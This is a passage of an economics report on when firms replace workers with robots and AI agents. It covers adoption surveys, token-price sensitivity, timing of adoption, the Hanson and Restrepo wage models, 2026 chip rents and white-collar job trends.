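The main forecast was close, though slightly low. But the totals aren't enough to establish that the 15% rule is right, because other causes could have produced the same growth. If wage savings had driven the growth, robots should have gone mainly to countries where labour is expensive. Instead, China installed 295,000 in 2024, 54% of the world total, according to the IFR, which credits the country's national robotics strategy. The United States, where wages are much higher, installed 38,000 in 2025.

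*Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* (2023), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, estimated how many robots each country's manufacturers would be expected to have, given their wages. It found that China had eight times as many as expected, South Korea 4.8 times as many, and the United States only 70% of the expected number.

The Chinese figure now looks too high. ITIF used a density of 322 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2021, but in June 2026 IFR gave 166, presumably because it now counts many more factory workers. A density of 166 would still be about four times the expected number by ITIF's standard.

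Subsidies probably explain part of China's robot installation figures, though their size is unclear. Guangdong province alone announced about $135 billion, while Boston Consulting Group put the total at around $6 billion. Subsidies fit the threshold model because they lower the price the factory pays. But ITIF's *I Haven’t Worked in Industry, But I’m Right About America’s Robot Problem* (2025) also describes officials effectively telling companies to install robots, which does not fit the model. ITIF wants American subsidies too, so it has a reason to emphasise policy, but wages alone do not easily explain the installation figures.

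The rule also fits poorly within the United States. A welder cost about $25 an hour in 2015 and a welding robot about $8, so welding had passed the 15% mark long before. Yet American makers of cars and other transport equipment had automated fewer than 8% of their tasks, though Zinser and colleagues thought 53% could be automated. Many of the remaining automatable tasks needed more flexible robots, which cost around $28 an hour, so high costs explain some of the gap.

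### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Esposito and Zhang report that 3.7% of employers used it to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 10% in October 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share was 17%. By October 2026 it had reached 24%.

The change in the survey question can make adoption appear to jump suddenly. *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Federal Reserve data in which about 18% of companies had adopted AI by the end of 2025, up 68% since September. The timing and size of that increase match the change in wording, so most of it was probably not new adoption.

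A larger share of workers than of firms use AI, since employees can start without waiting for their employer. A survey that Esposito and Zhang cite found that 45% of employed adults used generative AI for their job in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

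Workers have adopted generative AI quickly by historical standards. Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product, which they take to be GPT-2 in 2019 for language models. Seven years later, 45% of workers used generative AI, compared with 25% who used a computer at work seven years after the first mass-market PCs. Computers took 16 years to reach 46%. But a worker who asks a chatbot one question counts the same as one who gives agents most of the job, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much work has moved to machines.

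Whether falling prices alone could have produced the Census figures depends on how fast prices fell. In the bell-curve model, the rise from 3.7% to 10% is about half a standard deviation in 25 months. If costs fell 13-fold a year, they fell about 200-fold in that time. For a fall that large to bring in so few firms, the thresholds of the middle two-thirds of firms would have to span more than a billionfold range, which is absurd. But if prices fell by only 40% a year, as Zhu estimated, they fell by about two-thirds in total, and the thresholds of the middle two-thirds of firms would only have to range from an eighth of the median to eight times the median. Without better evidence on how firms respond to price, the adoption curve can't show whether price is the obstacle.

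### How AI use responds to price

For one report in its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic took a million exchanges from August 2025 in which businesses' own software called Claude, and matched them to a standard list of job tasks. It then compared how often businesses used Claude for each task with the cost of the tokens that task used.

Businesses used Claude more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks but made up far more of the use. Programming costs more because it uses many tokens, but Claude is also good at it, which may explain why businesses use it so much for this work.

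Anthropic compared tasks within the same broad occupational group and allowed for differences in how people work with Claude on them. Among these tasks, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use. At that rate, a 10% price cut would raise use by about 3%, and halving the price would raise it by 22%. Bain found that token use grew by 450% in a year when prices halved. If the estimate is roughly right, most of that growth came from something other than price, such as better models and longer agent runs.

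The estimate has serious limits. It covers only tasks that Anthropic's customers already gave to Claude, so it leaves out the firms and tasks that high prices had kept away. It also compares different tasks at a single point in time. A task that needs more tokens may be harder as well as more expensive, and controls for occupation can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of cost. Anthropic calls the analysis preliminary and notes that it doesn't measure how customers respond to competitors' prices.

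The firm's own cost comparison also predicts low sensitivity to token prices. In the $480 task, the machine's cost is made up of $15 for tokens, $90 for instructions and checking, and $30 for set-up, so tokens are only 11% of the total. Cutting token prices by 10% lowers the full cost by about 1%. If that raised use by 3%, firms would be quite sensitive to the full cost.

Later data show a similar pattern. Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used 2.5 times as many tokens. There are large exceptions. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks used a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists earn about three times as much. Many chat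 users also pay a flat subscription, so they have little reason to economise. Still, the overall pattern suggests that people use more tokens on valuable work, and that a low price alone doesn't attract much use.

### Other causes of delay

#### Finding the information

An agent can't do a task well without the information an experienced employee would use. For a change to a program, most of that information is in the code, which the agent can read. For a sales strategy, some of it is in a customer database, but the rest is in the heads of the people who know the customer. Anthropic suggests that access to such information may limit complex uses of AI more than the models' abilities do.

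In the August 2025 data, tasks with 1% more input had 0.38% more output. If the same relationship held for a single task, doubling the output would take about six times as much input. At GPT-6 Astra's launch prices, this would raise the token bill for the $480 task from $15 to about $72, which the firm could easily afford. The main expense would be the time people spend writing down what they know, which could take many hours and would have to be repeated as customers and products change.

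#### Reorganising the work

In 1904, eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened, electric motors supplied only a tenth of American factory power, as Esposito and Zhang note. Factories had to redesign their layouts to make full use of motors, and those that only replaced a steam engine with a motor missed most of the benefit.

The same agent can therefore produce benefits sooner in one department than another. Esposito and Zhang give the example of a software company that uses AI to answer support requests. The company already has customers, a queue of requests and a standard for a good answer, so it can start saving time soon after connecting the agent. An entrepreneur who uses the same AI to write a new product gets the code quickly but still has to find customers, test whether the product is reliable and arrange how to sell it.

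#### Trust and liability

Costs can also vary too much for a manager to rely on the average. Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance whom Rogelberg interviewed, said AI has to become both cheaper and more predictable. Rogelberg also mentions an engineer who said an agent had destroyed his database. A firm with little experience of agents can't tell how likely such a failure is.

Liability adds to this when the firm must compensate others for the damage. If an agent working on the $480 task had a 1% chance of causing a $20,000 claim that an engineer would have avoided, the expected cost would be $200 per task, and the most the firm should pay for inference would fall from $360 to $160. A cautious firm might refuse to use the agent even at $15, particularly if one claim could bankrupt it.

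How much each of these causes delays adoption is unclear. The evidence is strongest for scattered information, because Anthropic has usage data, though only from one company's customers. The evidence for reorganisation is mainly historical, and there is little evidence on liability. All of these causes raise the full cost of using a machine without changing the price of a token, so a firm that delays adoption because of them may be following the threshold rule correctly.

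### When waiting pays

A firm that could save money with today's agent might save more by waiting for a better one. Anthropic cites the economists Hall and Khan, who wrote in 2003 that a firm's choice at any time is whether to adopt now or later, since it can decline today and change its mind.

Suppose set-up costs $48,000. Today's agent would save the firm $30,000 a year after upkeep, and next year's would save $45,000. Over four years, ignoring interest, the firm would gain:

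| Choice | If the set-up carries over | If the firm must repeat the set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, switch to the new agent next year | $117,000 | $69,000 |
| Adopt now, keep the old agent | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| Wait a year, then adopt the new agent | $87,000 | $87,000 |

If the set-up carries over, a firm that waits a year loses the first year's savings of $30,000. At 10% interest, delaying the set-up would save it only $4,800. Waiting would make sense only if the first year's savings were smaller than that interest, or if set-up were about to become much cheaper.

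If the firm has to start again with each new agent, waiting is the best choice. If part of the set-up carries over, the firm should wait if repeating the lost part would cost more than the first year's savings, which here means losing more than 62.5% of the set-up. The new agent also has to be much better. If it saved less than $40,000 a year, the firm would do better to adopt the old one now and keep it.

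Cheaper tokens rarely produce an improvement that large. With an 80% success rate, the agent in the $480 task saves $279 before set-up, and free tokens would add only $15. A firm that gave up a year's savings to get free tokens would need almost 19 years to recover them, even if it could never switch agents. Waiting makes more sense when tokens are most of the cost. If they cost $200 per task, the agent saves only $94, and a fall to $15 would add $185, so a firm that couldn't reuse its set-up should wait for the lower price.

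Much of the set-up for an agent probably carries over to a new model, which can usually use the same cleaned-up data, test cases and connections to the firm's systems. Staff also still know how to write instructions. A model trained specially for the firm is harder to reuse, and so is hardware bought to run it.

Farmers had a better reason to wait than most firms do now. Someone who bought a reaper in 1840 got a heavy, unreliable machine and would have to pay full price again for an improved one in the 1850s. By 2015, buyers of welding robots had little to gain from waiting. Zinser and colleagues expected the cost of an installed system to fall from $133,000 in 2014 to about $103,000 in 2025, or roughly $3,000 a year, while a robot that replaced one full-time welder would save about $35,000 a year.

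### Adopting above the threshold

Some firms adopt a machine that costs more per task than a person because it can do what hiring couldn't do in time. RSS Manufacturing, a Californian maker of plumbing fixtures with 72 employees, had an order for 700 valves a month but could make only 400 with two shifts. It bought a small robot arm to feed its milling machine around the clock and filled the order in 11 days. At the old rate, adding a third shift of workers would have raised output to only about 600. How the robot's hourly cost compared with a wage hardly mattered, because the alternative was to lose part of the order or buy another milling machine. Zinser and colleagues chose this case to show robots succeeding, so it doesn't show how often such purchases work out.

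Speed can matter in the same way for an engineering task. Suppose a fault costs a firm $100 a day in lost sales. An agent could fix it tonight at a full cost of $600. An engineer's time would cost only $480, but the engineer is busy for two days. Waiting would add $200 in lost sales, for a total of $680, so the agent is the better choice.

Farmers also bought reapers as insurance against labour shortages. Grain has to be harvested within a few weeks, and Olmstead quotes an observer who wrote in 1862 that the machines freed farmers from having to find extra workers at a critical moment. At 20 bushels an acre and 75 cents a bushel, a 25-acre crop was worth $375. If a shortage of workers would have cost the farmer a fifth of the crop one year in five, the reaper prevented an average loss of $15 a year. With $11 of saved labour, the total benefit was $26 a year. That exceeded the reaper's yearly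 cost of $20.40, even though the farm was little more than half the size of David's threshold.

These purchases can be sensible, but some early adoption is a mistake or an experiment that grows out of control. Rogelberg reports that Microsoft pushed its engineers to use AI, then cancelled most of its direct licences for Claude Code and moved the engineers to GitHub's Copilot, which Microsoft owns. A licence is easy to cancel, so a firm can try an agent before it knows whether the savings are real.

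## How mass adoption changes compute prices and wages

The firm's calculation treats the price of compute and the cost of an engineer as fixed, which is reasonable because a single firm is too small to affect either. But if thousands of firms adopt agents at once, their demand for chips raises the price of compute. They may also hire fewer engineers, which would lower engineers' pay. Both changes make machine labour less attractive than the first firm calculated.

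In the $480 task, the firm can spend up to $360 on inference. If the hourly cost of engineers fell by 10%, to $108, that limit would fall to $321. An agent that used $340 of tokens would then lose money instead of saving it, while one that used $15 would still save money.

### Hanson's model

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models an economy in which computers first help workers and later replace them. Output is

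*Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ*

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour can come from people (H) or from machines intelligent enough to replace them (U), so L = H + U.

At first, intelligent machines cost too much to be worth building, so U is zero. The wage is then αY/H, which rises in step with output per person. Cheaper ordinary computers raise output, so they raise wages too.

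Once intelligent machines are cheap enough, investors build them until a machine earns just enough to cover its cost. People who do the same work can't earn more than the machine does, so

*yearly wage = price of the machine × (interest rate + yearly rate at which the price falls)*

The owner has to recover the interest on the purchase and the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper. If interest is 10% a year and machine prices halve every two years (a continuous rate of about 35% a year), a $500,000 machine has to earn about $223,000 a year. Two years later, an equally capable machine costs $250,000 and has to earn only about $112,000 a year, so the worker's pay also halves.

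Hanson's example uses the same halving time. The economy grows by 4.3% a year before the change and 45% a year afterwards, because investors can add machine workers much faster than the human population grows.

In a more gradual version, people's advantage over computers varies by job, and computers take over jobs starting with those where it is smallest. Hanson calculates that computers could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years if people's advantage is three times as large at the 75% point as at the 25% point. Computer prices fall to a quarter of their starting level over that time. By Hanson's equations, wages fall by only about a quarter, because people's larger advantage in the remaining jobs offsets much of the fall in computer prices, while output per person more than doubles.

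Wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices if there is a limit to people's advantage over machines in any job. Wages could keep rising if people's advantage in the last few jobs were large enough. They would also grow with the economy again if customers insisted on a human for some services, perhaps for status. People could live well on low wages if they owned enough of the machines, but that wouldn't help an engineer with no investments.

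The economy of 2026 still looks like Hanson's first phase. Hanson cites his earlier projection, based on past growth, that the world economy would probably start doubling every year or two around 2025, and nothing close to that has happened. His model assumes that computer prices fall at the same rate however many machines firms buy, so mass adoption can lower wages in the model but cannot raise chip prices.

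### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes the opposite assumption about supply: the economy has a fixed amount of compute at any moment, which firms must allocate, but that amount grows without limit over time. Restrepo also assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with enough compute.

In the long run, pay for work that machines also do becomes

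*wage = value of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to do the person's work*

A worker's labour is worth the cost of the compute it saves an employer. If someone can do several kinds of work, the kind that would take the most compute per hour to replace sets their wage. Suppose an engineer can either fix routine bugs or trace rare hardware faults. A machine would need $4 of compute to match an hour of the engineer's bug fixing and $50 to match an hour of fault tracing. The engineer should specialise in tracing faults and would earn $50 an hour.

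Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which does not. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Firms would automate that work if it paid more than the cost of the compute that could replace it, so its wages stay below that cost. Supplementary work can therefore still provide jobs, but its wages don't keep up with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

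Total wages nevertheless end up at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy their work can't be worth less than that. Some workers can still lose heavily, even if total wages don't fall. The result also assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce inputs. If electricity or land is scarce too, people in the zone have to bid against data centres for it, and total wages can fall.

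Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion* that these predictions are for a world with AGI and abundant computing. Such abundance is far off if machines need as much computing as a brain. Restrepo puts the economy's total capacity at 10²¹ FLOP/s, equal to only 100,000 brains at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. To match eight billion people, capacity would have to grow 80,000-fold, which would take about 16 years if it doubled every year. Agents already do some software work with much less computing than a brain, so engineers could feel the effect sooner than most workers.

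#### Gradual and sudden wage changes

How wages reach their long-run level depends on what was limiting automation. If firms know how to automate a task but lack the compute, they automate it gradually as chips become available, and wages change smoothly. If they have the compute but not the software, a new model can suddenly make the task cheap to automate. When that happens to the last task a group of workers can do, their pay drops immediately to the cost of the compute needed to do the same work.

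The evidence on agents fits the second case better, since their successful runs on software tasks cost about 3% of what a person would. Engineers still earn far more than an agent's tokens cost because they also do other work, such as writing the agent's instructions and checking its results. Restrepo's model gives a reason to worry about what happens when agents can do that work too.

### The comparative-advantage argument

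Some economists are more hopeful, because a chip working on one task can't work on another. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it may be more profitable to save the chips for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare this to trade between people and ants, which could benefit both sides even though the ants are small and weak. Moravec made an early version of this argument when he said that a rare supercomputer shouldn't be wasted on imitating one person.

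Suppose a difficult four-hour task needs 60 hours on a B200 chip, along with the usual 45 minutes of an engineer's time and $30 of set-up. After the set-up cost, the agent saves $360 of labour, or $6 per chip-hour. But B200s rented for $9.52 an hour in November 2026, so the chips would cost $571 and the firm should give the task to the engineer instead.

That is true even if the firm owns the chips. It could rent them out for $571 and pay the engineer $360 to do the task, leaving it $211 better off than using the chips itself. Using the chips seems to save $208 only if the firm counts just their ownership cost, which is $152 at $2.53 per chip-hour.

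The engineer's advantage depends on the rent staying high:

| Price of a B200 chip-hour | Chip cost for the task | Most the engineer can cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $9.52 (rent in November 2026) | $571 | $185 |
| $6.00 | $360 | $120 |
| $3.76 (cost of owning, three-year life) | $226 | $79 |
| $2.53 (cost of owning, six-year life) | $152 | $56 |

If rents fell to the cost of owning the chips, the engineer could keep this work only by taking a large pay cut. Better software would have a similar effect. If the agent needed 30 chip-hours instead of 60, it would be cheaper than the $120 engineer even at a rent of $9.52.

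For most tasks that agents already do well, a shortage of chips gives engineers almost no protection. If about $7.20 of the $15 token bill for the ordinary $480 task is for compute, the task uses less than one chip-hour. Chip rents would have to rise almost fifty-fold before the engineer became cheaper.

#### Where the argument fails

Comparative advantage implies that people will have something useful to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive if machines cost less to maintain than people do.

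Restrepo objects that compute keeps growing while the number of people does not. Suppose each product needs an hour of machine design and an hour of human inspection. If compute grows tenfold, machines can design ten times as many products, but people can't inspect them all. The price of an inspection rises until it is worth using some of the new compute for inspections too. From then on, the cost of the compute needed for an inspection limits what an inspector can earn.

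This is consistent with trade theory. In David Ricardo's original example of two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise completely. A country with far more resources than its partner may make both goods and set their relative price. Here, the machines correspond to the larger country.

The objection applies only to bottleneck work, and only once compute is plentiful. Until then, the scarce-chips argument is sound, but scarcity protects people mainly in work that needs a lot of compute.

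### Chip rents and supply in 2026

If adoption makes compute more expensive, chip rents should rise even as manufacturers supply many more chips. This is roughly what happened in 2026. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its third fiscal quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. Some of that increase came from higher prices, so the number of chips probably grew by less than 110%, but supply clearly expanded greatly.

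Rents for some Nvidia chips rose. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Kress told investors in November that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October. Kress had a reason to choose the most impressive leases, and some other rents were falling by then. But chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, so any increase in rents for older chips suggests that demand was growing faster than supply.

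In November, paid use of large AI models rose by 79% from the month before and the average token price fell by 39%, so spending rose by only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The average is weighted by use, so it falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no provider cuts a price.

Mass adoption has raised the hourly rent of chips without raising the price of tokens. Token prices can fall while rents rise if each chip produces more tokens, customers choose smaller models or providers accept lower margins. So far these changes have more than offset the higher rents.

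Even if rents doubled and providers passed on the whole increase, the token bill for the $480 task would rise only from $15 to about $22.

#### Limits on supply

High rents give companies a strong reason to add chips, which should narrow the gap between rents and the cost of owning. How long this takes depends on Nvidia's suppliers as well as Nvidia. In August, Nvidia warned of shortages of memory components, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November, so more chips were on the way. It also reports that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing plans for the 2028 financial year, so those chips might not be cheap.

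Electricity is a small part of the cost of a chip-hour, so expensive power alone would rarely make an engineer the better choice. But an owner who can't get a grid connection can't run more chips at any price. A shortage of power therefore raises rents mainly by limiting the number of chips in use, and it could keep rents high after the chip shortage ends.

### White-collar employment

Evidence on wages is harder to interpret. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the two organisations estimate the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. That is about 4.5% of the 33.4 million jobs expected on that trend.

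White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The old trend predicted that white-collar employment would grow by 800,000, so the gap is about 1.5 million jobs. The researchers attribute it to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. A firm would probably cut staff this way if agents freed part of each engineer's time, since it could leave a post empty when somebody left.

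However, the researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose, and firms had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. The timing also makes AI a more plausible cause of the later part of the shortfall than of its beginning. In September 2023, five months after the decline began, only 3.7% of employers used AI to produce goods or services, and agents that could do hours of engineering work arrived about two years later.

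Comparing industries helps separate the effect of AI from changes that affected the whole economy. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries where AI use is widespread was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. This difference is better evidence of an effect from AI, though the industries where AI use is widespread may also have hired more heavily during the pandemic.

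Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* that postings for beginner software developers fell by 27% in four years while pay for senior developers jumped. This could reflect both of Hanson's effects, with agents replacing juniors and making the seniors who direct them more valuable. If so, the threshold is moving in two directions. A firm that compares an agent with a senior engineer can now afford to pay more for inference, while one that compares it with a beginner may find that beginners have become cheaper.

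Esposito and Zhang collect several other studies, with mixed results:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings and hours in Denmark, two years after adoption | No effect larger than 2% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations | 16% relative fall in employment |
| Revelio Labs, August 2026 | All ages in the most exposed occupations | 7% relative fall in employment |
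| Chen, Srinivasan and Zakerinia | US job postings after ChatGPT | Routine roles down 13%, analytical, technical and creative roles up 20% |

The studies are easier to reconcile if the effect so far is mostly on who gets hired. A fall in hiring affects young workers first and takes years to change the average for all workers. Job postings also measure hiring imperfectly, because firms fill some jobs through referrals or internal moves.

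Esposito and Zhang's own data on US industries show no clear effect through the first quarter of 2026. Since late 2022, existing workplaces in industries more exposed to language models had lost slightly more jobs than those in less exposed ones. The difference was 1.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Sudden and gradual adoption

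Esposito and Zhang use a model to explain why payroll data might show so little. In the model, AI becomes 50% more efficient in its use of compute, and founders need less effort to start a new product. Firms apply the adoption rule by comparing the cost of compute and human review with a wage. Compute gets more expensive as firms use more of it, and wages adjust to the demand for workers.

Existing firms can cut the labour in each product immediately, but they need time to find customers for more output. New firms need time to develop their products. Demand for labour therefore falls before it recovers, and the size of the fall depends on how quickly the efficiency gain arrives:

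| | Gain arrives at once | Gain spreads over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in hired hours | 4.6%, immediately | 0.23%, after about four years |
| Largest fall in real wages | 9.2% | 0.10% |
| Hours back to normal | After about 3 years | After about 7 years |
| Hours after 15 years | 0.3% higher | 0.3% higher |

The fall in wages limits adoption after the sudden gain in efficiency. If wages and compute prices didn't change, the 50% gain would let firms automate tasks that need 50% more compute. With wages 9.2% lower, they would stop at tasks that need about 36% more, or less than that if compute became more expensive.

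How much the price of compute rises depends on how flexible supply is. In the main version of the model, using 10% more compute raises its price by 10%. If supply is much less flexible, the same increase raises it by about 46%, and if supply is much more flexible, by about 2.4%. In a version where existing firms can expand immediately, consumption after 15 years is 5.7% higher with the inflexible supply and 8.0% higher with the flexible one. A lasting shortage of chips or power would therefore reduce the benefits of AI and slow the replacement of workers.

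Esposito and Zhang argue that a sudden gain of this size would have caused a visible break in US payrolls, and there was none. The gradual case fits the data, but so would AI having no effect on employment, because a fall of 0.23% is too small to distinguish from ordinary noise in payroll statistics. The 4.5% shortfall in white-collar jobs is close to the 4.6% in the sudden case only by coincidence, since the shortfall built up over years and covers only part of the workforce.

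The recovery in hours isn't guaranteed either, because it depends partly on how people respond to becoming richer. If they choose more leisure than the main version assumes, hours are still 0.5% below normal 15 years after a sudden gain, though this would reflect choice rather than a lack of jobs.

The most doubtful assumption in these simulations is that AI efficiency rises by only 50% over seven years, or about 6% a year. The cost of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year, which amounts to a 50% efficiency gain in about two months. The cost of useful work may well fall more slowly, but an efficiency gain several times larger than 50% over the same seven years would probably reduce hours and wages by more than in these simulations.
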